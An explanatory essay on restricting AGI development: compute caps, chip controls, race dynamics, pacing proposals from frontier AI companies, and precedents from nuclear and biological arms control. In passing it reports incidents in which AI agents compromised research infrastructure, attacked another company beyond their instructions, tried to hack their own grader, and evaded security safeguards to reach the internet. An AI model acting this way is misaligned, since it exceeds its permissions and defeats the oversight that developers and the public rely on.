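# Can Restricting AGI Development Delay or Prevent Powerful AI? The Reach and Limits of Non-Proliferation

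## What does it mean to restrict AGI development?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work. Restricting its development means limiting who may build it or how fast they may go, or banning it altogether. Advocates of restriction worry that people could lose control of such a system, or that someone could use it to do catastrophic harm. Some want careful developers to refrain from building AGI that acts on its own, and governments to stop everyone else. People who accept the danger still disagree about whether such restrictions would hold, and for how long.

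Definitions of AGI vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires AGI to match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and measures AI systems with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines it as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, arguing that human abilities are not general. Without an agreed definition, experts will not agree on when AGI has arrived, so the more detailed proposals restrict things an inspector can count, such as chips and calculations.

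Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) most fear superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. They expect AGI to come first. The treaty they draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would stop development before anyone builds an AGI that can do AI research, because such a system could quickly produce more powerful successors.

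An AI is agentic if it pursues goals over many steps by acting on its own, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, describes its own shift from chatbots to agents in *When AI builds itself*. Early on, staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted in the results themselves. By 2026, agents were running code and passing hours of work to other agents. No person has to approve each step an agent takes, and worries about losing control of AI are mostly about agents.

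### Refraining and blocking, delay and prevention

Restricting AGI development can mean refraining, where a developer chooses not to build a system, or blocking, where one or more governments stop others from building one. Anthropic notes that a single laboratory could pause without anyone else's consent, but that this would mainly change which developer leads. A whole country can also refrain. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would take a couple of years to catch up. These guesses are rough, but they explain why almost every proposal for a delay of more than a few months includes some blocking.

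Delay and prevention are also separate claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the other. Restriction delays AGI if AGI arrives later than it otherwise would have, and prevents it only if it does not arrive at all while the restriction stands. An export ban that sets a rival back two years delays that rival's AGI without preventing it. Prevention has to keep working against every capable actor, while a delay has served its purpose once people have used the time it gained.

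Most current proposals call for delay, including some that sound like bans. Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until someone can build it safely. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. Such a ban would be permanent only if those conditions were never met.

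Pacing is a milder restriction that means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says explicitly that he does not mean a halt to training. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety work. (The frontier is the most capable AI at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build it.) *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that slowing and halting need largely the same mechanisms, because a government that wants to do either must be able to see who is training what.

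### What governments and companies can restrict

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". People supply the skill to combine them. Proposals for restriction aim at some of these inputs, or at the finished product:

- Chips. A government can control who buys AI chips and the machines that make them. Scher and colleagues would also forbid anyone to keep more than sixteen H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. The H100 is a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
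- Training runs. A compute cap is a legal or agreed limit on the computing power that goes into training a model or into AI research.
- Research. Better methods let developers do more with the same chips, so Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research as well.
- Access to finished models. A company can keep a model private, or a state can forbid its release. Timing matters a great deal here. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it afterwards, and the files of the largest public models come to only about a terabyte. Barnett knows of no way to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.
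- People and ideas. Inspectors could interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Barnett notes that few people can currently advance the frontier, which helps, and that they can move to countries that refuse inspectors, which does not.

How far a restriction reaches depends on who imposes it. A company can restrict only its own work, and even then the computing freed by restricting one model can go to others. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. In August it confined its Astra model to more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that Astra's share of the computing for the affected kind of training fell by 59% within a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the computing this freed, so the company's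 total use of computing for that kind of training hardly changed.

A state can impose rules on every company in its territory and block exports of what is made there. A coalition can close more of the gaps, but its members must agree on what to limit. Amodei wants companies in democracies to set common limits first, with governments helping to remove legal obstacles, and authoritarian states to join later as far as possible. Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China and use their combined influence to bring in nearly everyone else. Only an agreement among all states would leave no country or company outside the limits.

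### Training compute and effective compute

Training a model means running a very large number of calculations over data. Researchers count these in floating point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic, and the total for one model is its training compute. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed. In a worked example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, assumes that a training run gets 30% of that speed. At that rate, 1,000 H100s running for two months would perform a little over 10^24 FLOP.

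Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. By their figures, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the treaty would prohibit any new training run of that size.

Compute is only half of the account, because methods improve. Algorithmic progress is improvement that lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also measures it from the other side, as the capability that developers gain when the compute stays fixed. Effective compute combines the quantity of calculation with the quality of the methods:

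E = C × A

Here C is training compute in FLOP, and A is the efficiency of the methods relative to those of some starting date, when A equals 1. Scher and colleagues would allow sixteen H100s outside monitored sites. On Epoch AI's assumptions, these chips would need between six and seven years to perform 10^24 operations, the threshold at which the prohibition begins. If researchers found methods ten times as efficient, A would rise to 10, and the same chips would reach the same effective compute in about eight months, using only a tenth as many operations.

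A cap on C therefore does not stop E from growing. To hold E constant, regulators would have to lower the cap as fast as A rises, which is by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to the estimates Barnett collects. Growth in C has still contributed more than growth in A. According to one estimate cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), raw compute grew about ten-million-fold over a decade, while better methods added a factor of more than ten thousand.

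The formula is a simplification. According to the same paper, some improvements have their full effect only in very large training runs, so the gain in A partly depends on continued growth in C. If that is right, a cap on compute would also somewhat slow improvement in the methods.

### Why advanced chips are a point of leverage

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues for controlling chips because they are physical objects. Sellers can refuse to supply them, and inspectors can count them. Large clusters are also hard to hide because they fill data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity. Ideas are harder to control because they spread through papers, conversation and people who change jobs.

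The narrow supply chain adds to the leverage. A few companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the leading AI chips. Virtually all of these chips are made in a small number of factories, including those of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors. The factories need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest circuit patterns and are sold only by the Dutch company ASML. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that each machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML has 5,100 suppliers. A government that can influence a few firms in friendly countries can therefore influence who gets advanced chips anywhere.

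It is uncertain how long the position will last. Based on ASML's history, Low and colleagues take the late 2030s as the starting point for any forecast of commercial-scale Chinese EUV machines. In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put it three to five years from mass production, with problems of output power and stability still to solve. That timeline is compatible with the late 2030s for complete machines, since the light source is one part of a very complicated machine. Epoch AI estimates that even a company that can buy every machine it wants needs four to five years to build a new cutting-edge factory.

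New chips are also easier to control than old ones. Barnett thinks tracking chips as they leave a few factories is much easier than finding those already resold or smuggled.

### Where things stand, and how the idea grew

As of December 2026, American companies lead in AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among publicly available models. The best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) is the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind. Companies may have stronger models that they haven't released.

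AI also does a growing share of AI research. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI did 3.1 workdays of work for each workday of a human researcher, though people still chose the research priorities. Both companies are watching for recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models, which then do the same. Amodei believes it has begun. Recursive self-improvement would make restriction more urgent and harder, because rules written for human researchers would cover a shrinking share of the research.

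The idea of restriction predates these systems and is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them while five states kept theirs. Non-proliferation means keeping a dangerous capability from actors who do not yet have it. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so the AI proposals ask the leaders to give something up as well. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. No leading developer stopped, and Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense then, because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. That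 November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) turned the idea into a draft treaty, with principles borrowed from the nuclear treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues followed in 2025 with a longer draft built on verification. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. In an essay that September, Amodei presented pacing as compatible with keeping America's lead. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, report that President Trump showed no interest and that China's foreign ministry called the appeal "fearmongering".

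## If careful developers hold back, do others build it anyway?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that careful developers cannot prevent AGI just by refraining from building it. Suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so progressively weaker organisations become able to build it. His rough guess was that two years after the first developer can build a system capable of destroying the world, five others can too. If all the large developers refrained, they would delay the point at which someone builds such a system, but in his view only a severe halt to hardware and software progress everywhere on Earth would prevent it. He also argued that a careful developer would not solve the problem by building a weak, safe system, because someone else would later build a powerful one.

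Yudkowsky argues that restraint by careful developers won't prevent powerful AI, though he concedes that it would cause some delay. His argument is more convincing over a decade than over a year. For now, only a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, have the tens of thousands of chips that a frontier training run may need. If some of them hold back, the length of the delay depends on how far behind the others are.

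### Why a small lead makes caution expensive

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of teams racing to finish the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

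Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best is ahead of the second by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the second team has to cut its own to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team stays back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. So the leader takes precautions up to

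s = Δ / e

and no further, or full precautions if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity falls by half, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.4.

Extra teams raise the risk of disaster because they narrow the gap between the best two. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is full, going from two teams to five shrinks the average gap from one third to one sixth and raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the risk rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own. A team that can see a rival close behind knows how much caution it must give up to stay ahead.

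The model assumes one race with one winner, and teams that cannot make binding promises or check whether a rival is keeping one. If the leader of five teams drops out, the average gap between the best two remaining teams is the same as before, so the average chance of disaster does not change. But the model does not track when events happen, so it can't show whether a disaster would come later or whether anyone would use the extra time well.

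### How much delay a lead allows

Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for good. If the rival advances at the leader's former pace, it matches the leader's last model in six months. AGI and other later advances then arrive six months later than they would have, but they still arrive. Six months is the maximum delay, because the rival may speed up by hiring the leader's researchers, winning over its customers and renting the computing power the leader no longer uses.

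Slowing down uses up the lead in the same way. At half speed, a leader that starts six months ahead makes six months of progress in a year, while a rival at full speed makes twelve and draws level. The frontier is again six months later than it would have been. If the leader keeps holding back to gain more delay, the rival overtakes it, and the leader's restraint no longer affects the frontier.

All this assumes that the rival's speed has nothing to do with the leader. In practice rivals copy published methods, and a leader's success tells them which lines of research are worth paying for. They may also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Let k be the rival's speed after the leader stops, as a fraction of the leader's old speed. An advance that was d months away for the leader now takes the rival (6 + d)/k months, so

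delay = (6 + d)/k − d

When k is 1, the delay is six months for every value of d. When k is smaller, the delay grows with d and is no longer limited to six months. The formula applies if the leader withdraws its models when it stops. If the leader keeps them on sale, the rival can keep learning from them until it catches up, and slows down only after that, so the delay is 6 + d/k − d.

| Rival's speed after the stop (k) | Models withdrawn: delay to the next advance | Models withdrawn: delay to an advance a year further on | Models on sale: delay to the next advance | Models on sale: delay to an advance a year further on |
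|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.75 | 8 months | 12 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 6 months | 18 months |

Nobody knows what k is, since no leading developer has ever stopped for good, but there is some reason to think it is below 1. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company also accelerates the field. But if only one American company stopped, another would soon become the one to copy, and k would probably stay close to 1. If all the American companies stopped together, Chinese developers would lose the models they learn from, and k might fall further.

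According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei thinks that only a few months usually separate one American company from the next, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. On these estimates, one company stopping alone could delay powerful AI by a few months, and the whole American industry could delay it by six to twelve. Amodei hopes for a delay of a year or two, which American restraint could produce only if Chinese developers turned out to depend heavily on American ones, or if something else slowed them too.

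### Could developers settle for AI that does not act?

Developers would give up less by holding back if they could sell something safer than agentic AGI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues describe a candidate called Scientist AI. It has two parts. The first produces theories that could explain the available data and estimates how probable each one is. The second uses those theories to answer questions in the form of probabilities. If theories that fit the data disagree, the answer should be uncertain.

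Scientist AI is meant to have no goals and no means of acting. Bengio and colleagues also want to train it differently from a chatbot, which learns by imitating what people write and may pick up human motives such as self-preservation. Scientist AI would treat each sentence in its data as something a person wrote, and try to explain why they wrote it. People could use it for scientific research, including research on whether anyone can build safe agents. It could also serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm. Other software would block the action if the probability was too high.

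Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems of this kind would lose in the market. Customers want things done, and having a person approve and carry out every step is slow and expensive. He also argued that agents should become better than tools even at answering questions, because answering well involves choices that a tool isn't allowed to make, such as which data to collect, which experiment to run, when to use a calculator or a database, and how long to think before answering.

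Judging by the agents of 2026, Gwern was mostly right. They already write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a large share of the research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to ABC News, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the speed-up. A developer that gave up agents would lose that help and probably fall behind in building non-agentic systems too.

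Bengio and colleagues were right about the danger, though. In July a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei writes that the agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded their work. OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed training and tightened security, but both still sell agents.

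The guardrail looks like the most practical part of the proposal, because a company can use one without giving up its agents. A further problem with Scientist AI as a substitute for agents is that someone who obtained a very good one could turn it into an agent fairly easily. A short program could query it for the action that would best achieve some goal, carry out the answer, and repeat. Non-agentic systems can meet the demand for forecasts, explanations and checks, but they don't do the work that companies now buy agents to do, so a developer that offers only non-agentic systems leaves much of the market to its rivals.

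### From "rivals would continue" to a fourteen-day wait

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still maintained that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was unrealistic. He argued that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

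Anthropic's policies follow similar reasoning. Anthropic lists its plans as a company separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, citing the limitations of any single developer. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, it argues that where the most capable systems are built first matters because the political system there will shape the rules for their use. A company that believes this has a reason to keep developing advanced AI even if it would prefer that all developers move more slowly.

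In June, Anthropic's report on AI that builds AI discussed a verifiable pause, in which each developer could check that the others had stopped too. The teams in the race model lack this ability. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by employees of frontier companies, identified the same problem. It describes each company and country as under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

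By 12 September, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. He says this was because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned agents would do. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. The first step of his plan is for every frontier company to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once. The other two steps are the common limits among companies in democracies and the agreements with authoritarian states.

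The other laboratories responded within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX builds the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right", that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and that Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also said that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too, and that it need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

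The White House was hostile. Two days after the essay appeared, Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, quoted President Trump as saying that whoever wins with AI wins. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), Trump then called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. The accord partly supported the first step of Amodei's plan but did not slow any developer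 down.

On 30 November Amodei published *Part 2*, which sets out rules he would like Congress to pass and steps Anthropic would take without them. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would use the time to protect model weights from theft and improve alignment, meaning how reliably the models act on human intentions and values. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better systems for detecting misuse. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, after dozens had already moved.

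The second measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable. The company may use it for safety and security work straight away, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps to build the next. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes how far short of that the company's own wait falls. Research continues with older models in the meantime, which is one reason Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the resulting delay in weeks.

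Rivals gave mixed signals. On the day of the announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence and said the limits should change over time. Constantin notes that, a day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher that day. This is only weak evidence that holding back does a developer little financial harm. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and Nolan reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated over the weekend. A company that actually lost its lead might fare worse.

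### Too little, or too much?

Some critics think the new measures are far too weak. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when he thought the only safe course was to stop the car. After *Part 2*, Häggström (2026) revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, and no progress happens during the waiting periods, six waits of 14 days would delay that AI by 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, whatever others do.

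Häggström's arithmetic is fair, but the alternative he prefers has the same weakness. If American companies are only a few months apart, and the others kept their pace, a complete stop by Anthropic would also delay the frontier by only a few months. The case for stopping alone therefore depends mostly on how other people would respond. Häggström supports a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", and raising awareness is the more important part. A leading company that gave up its business because it thought the work too dangerous might persuade governments in a way that essays do not. The writer Scott Alexander has argued against the strategy, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended it.

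Events in 2026 offer a little evidence on whether restraint spreads. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators led OpenAI to make the same promise within days. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says it also works through hiring: when recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in it. But admitting evaluators barely reduces a company's lead, and there is much less evidence that rivals will copy measures that would delay them by months.

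Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the bargain is a good one, because Anthropic has to race to have influence at the top, and that pushes others to race faster too. Anthropic's position is also in tension, since rivals who follow its lead closely enough for its example to matter may depend on it enough for a stop to slow them down. If they would carry on unaffected, its example is probably worth less than Amodei hopes. Rivals might copy Anthropic's safety practices without needing its help with research, so its example could matter even if a stop would not slow them down, but Anthropic needs to show that this is the case.

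Other critics oppose even a mild slowdown. David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued in September that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. He also challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know they only wanted rules that favoured them. The measures of 30 November meet part of that challenge, but his point about adversaries is harder to answer. As Berkowitz put it, nobody in China was having the same kind of moment, and it isn't obvious why Chinese companies would wait while American ones fixed their safety problems.

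Amodei writes that if the democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He concludes that the democracies can use part of that lead to slow down, and should protect it by tightening export controls on chips. He also hopes to persuade China to slow down, and argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left both sides with a deterrent. Mowshowitz agrees that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

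So the objection about China does not rule out a slowdown that is shorter than the lead. But estimates of the lead differ, which limits how much of it anyone can safely give up. The best open-weight Chinese model is about three months behind the best public American one, while Amodei puts the gap with China at six to twelve months, and neither side knows exactly what the other has yet to release. If a government planned a slowdown around a twelve-month lead but had only three months, it would unintentionally lose first place.

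Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead of months allows. He would reverse Amodei's order and have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He thinks American companies should resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Such a pause gives up some of the lead for a chance at an agreement. If the talks fail quickly, America loses a few months of its advantage, but if they drag on, the negotiators have to decide when to give up while China gets closer.

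## Have states held back other dangerous technologies, and for how long?

A joint slowdown would require rival states to limit something each of them could build. States have tried this several times since 1945, with mixed results. Most countries still have no nuclear weapons, more than half a century after the treaty that forbids them to acquire any. But the treaty against biological weapons did not stop the Soviet Union from running a huge secret programme.

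### Nuclear weapons

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons began within a year of Hiroshima. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes how a panel guided by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own the materials and plants needed to make bombs. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator at the United Nations, added penalties that no country could veto and presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and discussing how to check compliance afterwards. The United States refused to give up its bombs before controls were in place, and the Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto. The Baruch Plan had failed by early 1947, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

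The Baruch Plan did not prevent the Soviet bomb or noticeably delay it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think there were more than enough reasons for it to fail. The United States and the Soviet Union mistrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable, so we can't tell whether a better offer would have worked. The dispute over who moves first could easily recur with AI, because a country that is ahead wants checks before it gives anything up.

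Later agreements were less ambitious. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* describes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), created in 1957, as much weaker than the authority Baruch wanted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The five states allowed to keep their nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised to work towards disarmament. The other members agreed to inspections and kept the right to civilian nuclear power. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

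People often judge the treaty against a forecast by President Kennedy, who said in 1963 that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 21 March 1963). There were six in 1970, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, and seven in 1975, after India's first test. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counts nine today.

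This comparison somewhat overstates the treaty's effect. Kennedy was defending his pursuit of a nuclear test ban, and his numbers described what might happen if diplomacy failed. Some of the countries he had in mind might have decided against a bomb anyway because of the cost. Still, many states were seriously interested. Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of technology, writes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

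The physics of nuclear weapons made their spread easier to limit. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Bomb designers usually want around 90%, and enriching uranium to that level takes a large industrial plant. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors can compare a country's records with its stocks to check whether that much is missing, but only at sites they know about. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme alongside its inspected sites until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed it, and the IAEA then sought wider rights of access.

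Security guarantees made nuclear weapons less necessary. West Germany and Japan could have built them but relied on American protection instead. South Korea started a programme in the 1970s and dropped it under American pressure. When confidence in a protector falls, interest in nuclear weapons tends to return. SIPRI reports that in 2025 several European states, including Germany, wanted nuclear-sharing arrangements with France and Britain to supplement the American ones.

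Non-proliferation efforts have so far prevented most countries from getting nuclear weapons. They delayed North Korea, which joined the treaty in 1985, by about two decades at best. Force also played a part in some cases, when other states bombed or sabotaged nuclear programmes. The treaty is now under strain. In May 2026 its members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row, and in November Iranian members of parliament debated leaving the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

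Nuclear arms control is a limited guide to AI because the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both came after the United States had built and used the bomb. They are evidence about stopping a weapon's spread, but not about preventing its invention. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and a similar outcome for AI would be a failure if even one uncontrolled superintelligence would be a catastrophe.

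### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, is stricter on paper because it bans the weapons for every member. Governments agreed to give up weapons their armed forces did not greatly value, since germs act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

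The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. From the early 1970s an organisation called Biopreparat developed weapons under cover of civilian research, and at its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which the Soviet government blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no proof until a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992.

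A major power had thus violated the convention for as long as it had been in force, and it had neither prevented nor delayed the Soviet weapons. Most other members seem to have complied, though the Soviet case shows that apparent compliance is weak evidence. They had little reason to fear detection, so they probably held back because the weapons had little military value and because they shared a horror of disease.

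Inspections might not have caught the Soviet Union either. A fermenter that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a country can regrow a destroyed stock from a single vial. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. AI inspectors would face a similar difficulty, because a data centre doing forbidden training may look much like one doing permitted work.

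### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and human cloning began to look possible. Many countries banned it. The UN General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research. Yet nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. Prevention has so far worked without a global treaty or inspectors. It depended on broad moral disapproval and weak demand. Cloning animals produces many failed pregnancies, and most people who want children have better options.

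Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to children. It became much easier after 2012, when researchers introduced CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Dozens of countries prohibit using it to start a pregnancy. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made it a crime to implant edited or cloned embryos.

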